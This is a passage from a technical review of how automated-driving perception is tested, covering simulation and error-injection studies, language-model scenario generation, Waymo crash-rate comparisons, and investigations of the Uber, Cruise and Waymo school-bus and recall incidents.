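| Report where the system falls short | Results for each scenario | Enough images of rare scenarios |
| Gain confidence that nothing unintended happens | Neuron coverage, to a small extent | A method with good evidence behind it |
| Show that the residual risk is acceptable | Risk-weighted tests, as in Schleiß and colleagues | Reliable weights, and the risk from unknown scenarios |

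Equivalence classes show why methods for testing ordinary software work poorly on neural networks. In a conventional program, a rule such as "if the speed is above 50" sends 60 and 70 through the same lines of code, so a test at 60 is good evidence about 70. A network has no such rule for medium fog. It may find a sign in one foggy image and miss it in the next, so engineers need many images from each class before they can trust the network. This need conflicts with the use of covering arrays, which save effort by using very few images.

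The demand about unintended behaviour is furthest from being met. Hawkins warns that the network might mistake a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign. The six conditions in the example describe how a real sign may look, so a test set could cover all 1,728 combinations without containing any trees or advertising boards.

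## Tests in simulation and on generated scenes

Testers who need a scene with trees, advertising boards or a wheelchair user in heavy rain can create it on a computer instead of waiting for a camera to record one. They can repeat the scene with thicker fog or with the wheelchair user in a brighter coat, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to brake. But they have to show that the network reacts to the artificial scene as it would to a real one.

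### Four ways to make a scene

A *game-engine simulator* builds a street from digital models of roads, vehicles and people, then calculates what a camera or lidar at a given position would record. Researchers often use CARLA, an open-source simulator based on the Unreal game engine. Testers control where each person walks, the angle of the sun and the density of the fog. Artists and programmers invented the rest, such as the texture of a coat and the way headlights scatter in rain. Labeling takes almost no work, because the software already stores the position of every object.

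*Altered real images* start from a recording, as in the rain and haze tests by Lu and colleagues and by Hawkins. The street is real, and testers control the alteration. The original labels still apply unless the added fog hides a labelled person. *CARLA2Real* (2024) instead starts from CARLA's simulated frames and restyles them to look more like photographs. It keeps the simulator's labels and can save each frame before and after the change. If the restyling blurs a distant pedestrian into the background, the label will still mark a pedestrian there.

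*Reconstruction* starts from a recorded drive. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the camera and lidar data, adjusting it until its rendered images match the recorded ones. Testers can then shift the car sideways, delete a parked van or add a cyclist. The labels come from the original recording and move with the objects. The model copies surfaces that the sensors recorded, but the software has to generate the rest, such as the far side of the van. The images therefore become less reliable as the test car moves away from the recorded route.

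*Generative video models* learn from recorded driving and generate new video from a tester's description, which may include text, a road layout and boxes for other road users. The description also has to serve as the label, but the video may not match it. If a tester asks for a child between two parked cars and the model generates an adult, or nobody, a correct detector will appear to fail. A person can check each video, but that is slow. A second network could do the checking, but it may make the same mistakes as the one under test.

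A generated video can convince human viewers and still differ from real footage in ways that affect a perception system. If the system fails on a generated scene, testers would have to reproduce the failure on a real recording or a test track to show that the weakness is real.

### Twenty-six digital pedestrians

Simulators can also label properties that people rarely record. *Instance Segmentation in CARLA* (2021) points out that some safety scores need the distance and speed of every object, which public driving datasets may not include. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) recorded each pedestrian's position, age, gender, skin colour and clothing colours, along with the sun's angle and the fog.

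CARLA did not supply these details, so the researchers modified its radar sensor. The modified sensor sends up to 200,000 rays into each scene and records which digital person a ray hits first. The researchers created 10,099 images of a small town with it. They used 7,394 of these to train a network that assigns a class to every pixel, and reserved the rest for choosing and testing the final version. They repeated the training from five sets of random starting weights.

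The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* summarises an experiment in which researchers placed a single pedestrian at many positions, from 6 metres left of the car to 7 metres right and from 10 to 35 metres ahead, in 2,046 images. The network outlined nearer pedestrians more accurately, but its performance also differed between left and right, so distance was not the only cause. In another experiment, the researchers kept the position fixed and swapped in each of CARLA's 26 pedestrians (20 adults and six children), by day and by night.

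In this study, how often a pedestrian appeared in the training images did not reliably predict how well the network handled that pedestrian, so adding more images of rare pedestrians may not fix its worst failures. Scores also varied widely for the same digital person. According to the Lamarr Institute summary, a low score for one shirt colour may come from a combination of location, contrast and occlusion (how much of the person is hidden).

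The study did not record occlusion, and its sensor can miss a pedestrian who shows only a few pixels. Gannamaneni and colleagues left such cases out of their first experiments, so the analysis could omit the woman whose sleeve shows behind the parked van. The network was also trained and tested in the same simulator, CARLA. This avoided any mismatch between real and artificial images, but a network trained on photographs may have different weak spots from those found in the study.

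### Searching the simulator for failures

With so many possible settings, testers need a way to find the dangerous ones. Bernhard (2024), in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, connected the object detector YOLOv5 to a simulated emergency brake. The scenarios came from the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme. Each strategy for choosing scenes had 1,000 test runs. Some strategies chose scenes at random or by pairs of values, while adaptive ones used earlier results to choose the next scene. Bernhard reports that the adaptive approach found failures efficiently and that retraining with the failure images made the detector more robust.

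*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) varied rain, cloud, time of day, traffic, road segment and camera faults in the CARLA simulator. Its two adaptive methods produced "high-risk" scenes 83% and 92% of the time, compared with 66% for random choice and 56% for a regular grid. A scene counted as high-risk, with or without a crash, if its risk score was above the level that only 5% of earlier calibration scenes had exceeded. Half of the score came from driving errors, such as running a red light, and half from the researchers' own model of the hazard.

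These studies give good evidence that adaptive search finds problems in a simulator faster than random search does. In Bernhard's study, the problems include failures of a widely used type of detector. Finding these failures faster does not show whether the same detector would miss the same pedestrian with a real camera.

### Skipping the images and injecting the errors

If the simulated images are the doubtful part, testers can leave them out. A *perception error model* takes the simulator's true list of objects, introduces mistakes and passes the result to the planning software. *CoPEM* (2022) writes this as

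PEM(*W*) = *W* + *E*

where *W* is the true state of the world and *E* is the error. For each object, the model first decides whether the car detects it, with a probability that depends on conditions such as where the object is. If the car does detect it, the model then adds a random error to properties such as position.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, used the Apollo driving software and the nuScenes recordings to work out such errors. They then simulated drives with the errors of a camera system, a lidar system and a combination of the two, without modelling the sensors themselves. They report that the drives exposed limitations in current evaluation scores.

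The timing of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose that a detector processes ten images a second and misses the woman at the kerb in 10% of them. If it misses her in 14 images in a row, or for 1.4 seconds, the car can no longer stop in time. An error model that draws each miss independently gives this a chance of 1 in 100 trillion. A real detector may miss her for that long once in 1,000 encounters because her coat matches the wall. The simulation would then almost never reproduce the resulting crash. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) notes that many error models generate errors as a sequence, which helps if the recordings contain enough long misses to learn from.

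Testers can also inject chosen errors to find out which ones the car can tolerate. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts six kinds of false output between perception and control, regardless of which sensor or network might have produced them. It measures their effect on collisions and on the smallest distance to another vehicle.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) removed all lidar points beyond a chosen distance, as heavy snow or fog might, while the car approached an obstacle at up to 80 km/h.

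| How far the lidar can see | Share of runs with a collision | Probability used for conditions this bad | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 60 m | 0% | 37% | 0 |
| 45 m | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| 30 m | 66% | 5% | 0.00040 |
| 20 m | 100% | 1.8% | 0.00070 |
| 15 m | 100% | 0.7% | 0.00026 |

The risk score multiplies the two percentages by a factor for crash severity. The collision column is consistent with a simple stopping-distance calculation. With a response time of half a second, a car at 80 km/h must brake at about 7 m/s² to stop within 45 metres, which is possible on a dry road. To stop within 30 metres, it would have to brake at about 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

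The probabilities are much weaker evidence. Each is exactly 2.72 times smaller than the one before, so they seem to come from an assumed exponential formula, not a count of foggy days. They also affect which condition seems worst. The car always crashes at both 20 and 15 metres, with almost the same severity, but 20 metres scores higher because the formula makes 15 metres rarer. The order could be different on a route through a foggy valley.

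A second experiment added noise to the lidar data. At a density of 0.30% nothing happened, at 0.75% the car behaved hazardously in every run without crashing, and at about 6% it crashed every time. Injection here lets engineers link the size of a perception error to its consequence, which tests on recorded images do not. The lidar results suggest a requirement to detect the obstacle from somewhere between 30 and 45 metres at that speed. Injection does not show how often a particular network will fail to meet this requirement, so engineers still have to measure that with real sensor data.

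### Language models as scenario writers

A search can vary only the factors it is given. Engineers have therefore begun to use language models to generate scenes, hoping to get cases that nobody thought to list, such as a man with a mattress or a child in a cardboard box.

Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a language model to turn descriptions from a hazard analysis, such as a child running out between parked vehicles, into CARLA programs. They report that, across 200 scenes, 94.2% of the code was free of syntax errors, 91.5% matched the intended meaning and 89.3% was complete. These figures show that the model can save programmers' time, but they don't measure whether the scenes expose failures that simpler methods would have missed.

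The same study reports 100% coverage of its parameters after more than 1,000 runs. The parameters are the car's speed (7 values), the other person's speed (5), their angle of approach (8), the distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). The measure checks only whether each value occurs at least once, so nine well-chosen runs could reach 100%. There are 15,120 possible combinations, and 1,000 runs can include at most 6.6% of them. The study also reports testing 87% of the combinations it had identified as critical. This figure is more informative, although it depends on how the critical combinations were identified.

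A more ambitious version feeds the results back to the language model. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that runs entirely on one laptop, so a company can keep its safety data on site. One language model receives descriptions of the environment, the system under test and its requirements, and writes scenes in a structured text format. A second model criticises each draft, the first revises it, and a simulator runs the result. If the system under test performs badly enough, the software prompts the first model for similar scenes; otherwise, it prompts for something different from the recent ones.

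The system under test was a simulated robot in a round room, not a car. It had to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles, using a seven-beam lidar and a navigation program trained by trial and error. The researchers generated 512 layouts with the language models and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran each layout 50 times. The language models' layouts caused more collisions and failed runs than the random ones. In one, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. A revised version, meant to be easier, had 89 collisions, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15.

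The tests found failures in a trained system, although only in simulation. Part of the language models' advantage over the random methods may come simply from using more obstacles and tiles. The language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random methods also chose smaller numbers. A comparison with a random method that always used ten obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much the language models' designs contributed beyond these higher counts. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles despite explicit instructions, and the researchers recommend catching such errors with ordinary software.

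Hodge and colleagues also group the written descriptions of failed scenes to identify triggering conditions, such as "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point". An assessor can read this more easily than a list of coordinates. But the language model wrote the description before the test, so the difficulty it describes may not be what caused the failure. Engineers could check by removing only the cluster and rerunning the test.

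To use the method on a pedestrian detector, engineers would also need a digital model of whatever the language model suggests. If it suggests a child in a cardboard box and the simulator doesn't have one, someone must build it, and the cardboard texture they choose may determine whether the detector finds the child.

### Failing for the wrong reason, passing for the wrong reason

That choice of texture raises the main objection to all these tests, which is that a network may perform differently on simulated images than on real ones. It may miss a simulated pedestrian because her skin is too smooth or her outline too sharp, and developers could then spend weeks fixing a weakness that doesn't exist on the road. Or it may detect her because the simulator left out what makes detection hard in reality. If the simulator draws the spray behind a lorry as an even grey haze, without dirty drops on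 the lens, detection will be easier in the test than on a real motorway.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between synthetic and real images to differences in object appearance, environment, sensors, background complexity and scene composition. Most measurements of the gap come from training. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of systems in which vehicles share sensor data, cites a drop of up to 40% in average precision when developers moved from a simulated dataset to a real one. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) examines a camera that records changes in brightness instead of whole images. Detectors trained only on CARLA's simulation of this camera did poorly on real data but improved markedly when training included some real recordings.

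The gap can also be small. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) almost closed it by training three-dimensional object detectors on synthetic data and then on only about 400 real frames. Part of the original gap came from the labels, because the synthetic boxes were larger than the hand-drawn ones. Pretraining on synthetic data and then training on the full real training set gave better results than training on real data alone.

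This result supports the use of simulation for training more than for testing. The 400 frames adapt the detector to real images but do not change the simulator. A manufacturer that tests a finished detector in simulation has the reverse problem, because the detector was trained on real streets and is tested on artificial ones.

### The same network on matched scenes

Testers can measure that problem by running the same unchanged network on a real scene and a synthetic copy of it. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, did this with 96 pairs. The real images came from KITTI, a collection of drives recorded in Germany. Virtual KITTI is a synthetic copy that follows the same camera route frame by frame. The researchers trained ten image generators to produce images from Virtual KITTI's scene layouts, then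 gave the real and generated images to three networks. One estimates a steering angle, one marks the area where the car can drive and one marks lane lines.

Agreement was poor. With the basic generator, the drivable areas in the real and generated images had an average intersection over union of 0.38. For lane lines, the average agreement was 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. Greater visual similarity did not guarantee closer agreement. The basic generator came closest to its target images, with a similarity of 0.59 out of 1. Another generator reached 0.25, and the researchers class its pictures as failures, yet its drivable areas overlapped the real ones by 0.58.

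Even when a network gives the same output for a real image and a generated one, it may have relied on different parts of each. To check this, Safaei and colleagues change each image as little as possible until the network's output shifts by a fixed amount. The pixels that had to change form a map of the evidence that matters most, and the researchers compare the maps for the two images. A steering network might give the same angle for both images while relying on lane markings in the real one and an odd patch of sky in the generated one. The angles would then differ if the sky changed.

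The ten generators, three networks and 96 pairs gave 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of them, or 15%, the image and output looked faithful but the evidence had shifted substantially. The researchers defined "faithful" and "shifted" by ranking the comparisons against one another, so the 15% is not an absolute error rate. A more robust result is that, in 60 further pairs from two other scenes, agreement between outputs had almost no correlation with agreement between maps (between −0.07 and −0.02). The maps are approximate, and a second way of producing them did not always rank the generators in the same order. Training the generators to preserve the evidence brought no significant improvement.

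None of the three networks detects pedestrians, so we can't apply these figures to the woman at the kerb. Matching the scenes is also hard. *C-DFF* (2026), an earlier paper from the same project, warns that poor alignment makes the two mechanisms look more different than they are. If the simulated camera sits slightly too high, testers may mistake the effect of the changed viewpoint for a rendering problem.

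### What matched tests would permit

Supporters of simulation can reply that a simulator only has to be good enough for a stated purpose, and that paired real and simulated tests can establish whether it is. Suppose testers stage 200 crossings on a track, rebuild each one in the simulator and run the same detector on both. The detector misses ten pedestrians on the track and ten in the simulator, a miss rate of 5% in each case, but it misses the pedestrian in both versions of only three crossings.

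This simulator is useful for finding failures. Three of the ten misses in simulation also happened on the track, so a crossing that fails in simulation is six times as likely to fail in reality as a randomly chosen one. Testers who can stage another 100 crossings should choose ones that the simulator flags.

The matching 5% figures are a coincidence, so testers can't rely on the match when estimating a failure rate. Of the 190 crossings that the detector passed in simulation, it failed seven in the real versions. In principle, testers can correct for this by measuring how often the detector fails a real crossing after passing the simulated version. But if the manufacturer will tolerate only one such failure in 10,000, the zero-failure rule requires about 30,000 staged crossings that the detector passed in simulation and then handled correctly in reality, so the simulator doesn't reduce the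 number of real tests needed to establish the rate.

Engineers are also more likely to discover that a simulation has wrongly failed a detector than that it has wrongly passed one, because a failure gives them a reason to stage the scene on a track and check whether the problem is real. They have no such reason after a pass, so the seven missed pedestrians may go unnoticed until cars meet people like them in service.

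## Records of cars in service: crash rates, recalls and investigated failures

Failures not found in testing may appear once cars carry passengers. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies since 2021 to report crashes of automated vehicles, usually with a short written account of each. Researchers can calculate a crash rate from these reports if they know how far the cars drove, but no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of the evidence on crash rates concerns Waymo.

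### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic statistics for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ across a city. They count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

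| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. An exact Poisson calculation, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the small count of three. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93, and the same calculation gives a reduction of between 84% and 97%.

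These intervals account only for chance, so errors in the benchmark would add to the uncertainty. One possible source of error is the correction for crashes that aren't reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without this correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%. Waymo also acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average.

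The size of the reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where the benchmark predicts 404, and two involving no other road user, where it predicts 72. Better perception does little to stop another driver from running into the back of a robotaxi, and front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from a predicted 169 to 88. They now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

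Waymo's own staff did this analysis. Journals have published earlier versions after peer review, most recently at 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes. Waymo's edition at 170 million miles gave reductions of 92% for serious injuries and 82% for all injuries, so another 100 million miles changed the result very little. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is an estimate, calculated by subtracting Waymo's injury crashes from the benchmark's and counting at least one injured person per crash.

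### What independent researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A scratched bumper would not count, even if it held an expensive sensor. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

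Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although Waymo had driven too little in Austin for that figure to be reliable.

The two analyses agree that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but they use different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo's page gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes unreported crashes and concentrates on the districts its cars use, whereas the Institute's counts police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the Institute's.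 The 47% figure understates the difference because Waymo's rate includes injuries too slight for most people to report. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is strong, but the exact percentage depends on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison.

The Institute's study can't show whether Waymo is safer for pedestrians or cyclists, because it includes only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The ratio of Waymo's cyclist crash rate to that of human drivers is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is consistent with a rate far below or far above the human one. Waymo's newer data are more informative, with nine crashes that injured cyclists against an expected 65, but no outside group has yet repeated that calculation.

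Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across several companies. Among the more serious crashes, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% for driverless cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

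Jang's study compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, so it doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the written accounts into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang decided which crashes were serious enough to compare. Automated cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. They were stationary in 65% of same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6% for human-driven cars.

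Operators write the accounts in these reports themselves, which may bias them. In 26 crashes in the same study, the coded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model reached that conclusion from the written account in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the coded data for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues judged who struck whom from the written accounts, so a similar bias may affect their figures.

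Insurance claims avoid that problem, since the other driver has a reason to file one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

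However, according to a recent Impact NYC report quoted in Miller's newsletter, Waymo's cars have a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's existing for-hire fleet, though fewer injury crashes overall. Miller rejects the finding. Professional drivers in slow city traffic could well be a tougher comparison than the average motorist. But Waymo's own count includes only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so reclassifying one or two would change the rate a great deal.

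### Deaths and unusual scenes

None of these studies covers enough miles to show much about deaths. The human drivers in the Institute's comparison had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crash involvements in Waymo's 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo had none, but this is only weak evidence that its rate is lower.

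Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference from human drivers. Its total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if one unchanged system drives the whole distance without a death. Waymo's miles come from several years of software releases and more than one generation of hardware.

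Safety in rare scenes is even harder to measure. If wheelchair users made up 1% of injured pedestrians, human drivers would have injured about one of them over the distance that Waymo has driven. A Waymo record with no such injury would therefore not show whether its cars were excellent at detecting wheelchairs or merely average. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, and the five cities it covers get hardly any snow.

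Teoh and colleagues caution that a system with a lower crash rate than human drivers isn't necessarily "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo agrees that the comparison doesn't establish what is safe enough, and addresses that question in the safety case it prepares before each release.

### Detected but not understood

Unlike a crash rate, an investigation often shows engineers which part of the software to repair, because it reconstructs what the car recorded second by second. A car may fail to detect something, detect it without determining what it means for driving, or determine that correctly and still do the wrong thing.

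On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away from her, travelling at about 44 mph, and firm braking would have stopped it in about 40 metres.

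The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's lane. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

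About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was coming. It then waited one second, a delay that Uber had built in to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software only began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert. The safety operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

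A test that accepted any correctly placed box, regardless of its class, would have rated most of those 5.6 seconds as successful detection. A test with pedestrian labels would have revealed the wrong class, but not the lost movement history or the one-second wait. Those two problems appear only when testers run the detector, the tracking and the planner together on a person crossing where the designers didn't expect pedestrians.

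The Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023 combined all three kinds of failure. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi hit her. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. As the car pulled over, it dragged her about 20 feet. Liu and colleagues give the same distance.

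Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate found that a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view until the car came to its final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Few people would think to include a picture of legs beside a front wheel in a set of pedestrian images. Even if the network had missed the legs, a rule to stay stopped after any collision with a person would have prevented the dragging.

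### Flooded roads and closed ramps

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involve subtler failures than either of these crashes. On 30 April it recalled 3,791 cars because the software could allow a car to "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways" (NHTSA, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads*). One Waymo car had entered an impassable road during severe weather in San Antonio.

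The slowing suggests that the software had responded to something about the water, although the quoted wording does not establish what it detected. Measuring detection accuracy probably would not have revealed the problem, because a network can correctly label both a shallow puddle and a flood that could carry the car away as "standing water". Their surfaces can look alike, and neither a camera nor a lidar can directly measure the important difference, depth, when the water is muddy. The car needed a rule for how to act when it couldn't tell how deep the water was.

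Waymo first tightened the limits on the weather in which its cars may operate and sent the cars an interim update. When the Los Angeles Times reported the recall, the company was still working on a full remedy. The weather restriction was sensible because it reduces the danger without requiring the network to estimate the depth of water.

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some of them drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The software repeatedly failed to recognise the closures, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This could mean that the network overlooked the signs, or that it detected every sign and cone but the planner still treated the ramp as open. The two faults would need different repairs. In the second case, mAP on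 cones and signs could be perfect, because mAP scores the detection of individual objects, and a closed ramp is an arrangement of familiar ones.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. According to NHTSA, the car turned across the front of the bus, past the barrier arm that protects crossing children, and then drove down the bus's left side past the stop arm.

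NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted in December, traces the error to a step after the car had detected the school bus and stopped. Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no trouble at school buses for a long time. A release dated 20 August then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

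Testing the perception network alone would not have found this, because the change was in prediction and the resulting action came from a rule that made sense for ordinary city buses. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but some incidents came close to one. In one incident, according to a letter from Austin's school district reported by Michigan Public (2025), the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

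The incidents continued after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted 19, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the software. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three after Waymo had finished updating the cars. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times buses pick up and drop off children, as the district had requested.

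A remote worker's mistake, rather than a software error, led an empty Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to the worker, who was in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

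On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query ...* (2026), an entry in a register based on press reports. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) also reports the investigation.

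That majority shows that the behaviour continued after the update, but the update may still have made it less frequent. Waymo's cars had used the faulty release for about nine weeks before the update, and almost a year has passed since. The fleet's weekly mileage has also at least doubled. Even if the update cut the rate of incidents by three-quarters, there could still be more incidents after it than before. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

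### A hidden child and a blinded camera

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. This resembles the case of the woman behind the parked van, except that the child was running. Even a perfect detector can't detect someone completely hidden behind an SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby, so it is more useful to ask whether the car should already have been driving more slowly, which a count of missed detections doesn't measure.

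Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires a person to watch the road throughout. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the cars had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system can detect when visibility is too poor and respond appropriately. A detector can score well at finding pedestrians in clear images without having this ability. Crash rates for a supervised system are hard to interpret because they reflect the combined performance of the software and the driver.

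### How a low crash rate can coexist with a dangerous scene

Waymo's recalls could all have happened without changing a figure in its comparison with human drivers.

| Waymo case | Where the failure lay | Effect on the published crash rates |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | Judging the danger of the water, or acting on it | None from San Antonio, which is not one of the five cities |
| Freeway construction | Detecting the closure or grasping its meaning | None, because the comparison excludes freeways |
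| School buses, 2025 | Acting, after the car had detected the bus and stopped | None, because no car hit anyone |
| School bus, January 2026 | A remote worker's wrong answer about the signals | None, for the same reason |
| Child in Santa Monica | Not yet established | Probably one injury crash |

Even if a school-bus incident had ended in a collision, Waymo's average serious-injury rate would hardly have changed. The faulty release was in use for about nine weeks at roughly two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles in total. In the same autumn, Austin counted 19 cars passing stopped buses. If one such passing in 200 seriously injured a child, the expected number of injuries would be about 0.1, or 0.005 per million miles. Adding this to Waymo's average of about 0.011 gives a rate of 0.016, which is still 92% below the human benchmark. The average would therefore not reveal the one-in-200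 risk, which parents would reasonably want to know about.

Three recalls don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and at ordinary junctions the cars have a far better record. A recall identifies a hazard, whereas the crash rate measures the total harm from all hazards, weighted by how often the cars have met them so far.

Service records also depend on someone noticing the error. Waymo found its first known school-bus error of this kind through its own monitoring, but much of the pressure in Austin came from the school district, whose buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Those cameras provided an independent check on the cars' behavior on public roads. No similar cameras record cars that pass too close to a wheelchair user at night, so a company may have a year of clean records for that scene and still not know how its cars behave in it.

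The mix of driving also changes as the service grows. Waymo's cars now drive on freeways and in cities, such as San Antonio, that its published comparison doesn't yet cover. A crash rate from surface streets in five cities gives little information about how a car will respond to a flooded highway or a coned-off ramp, the settings where two of Waymo's three most recent recalls began.

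## Complete safety cases and what engineers report about building them

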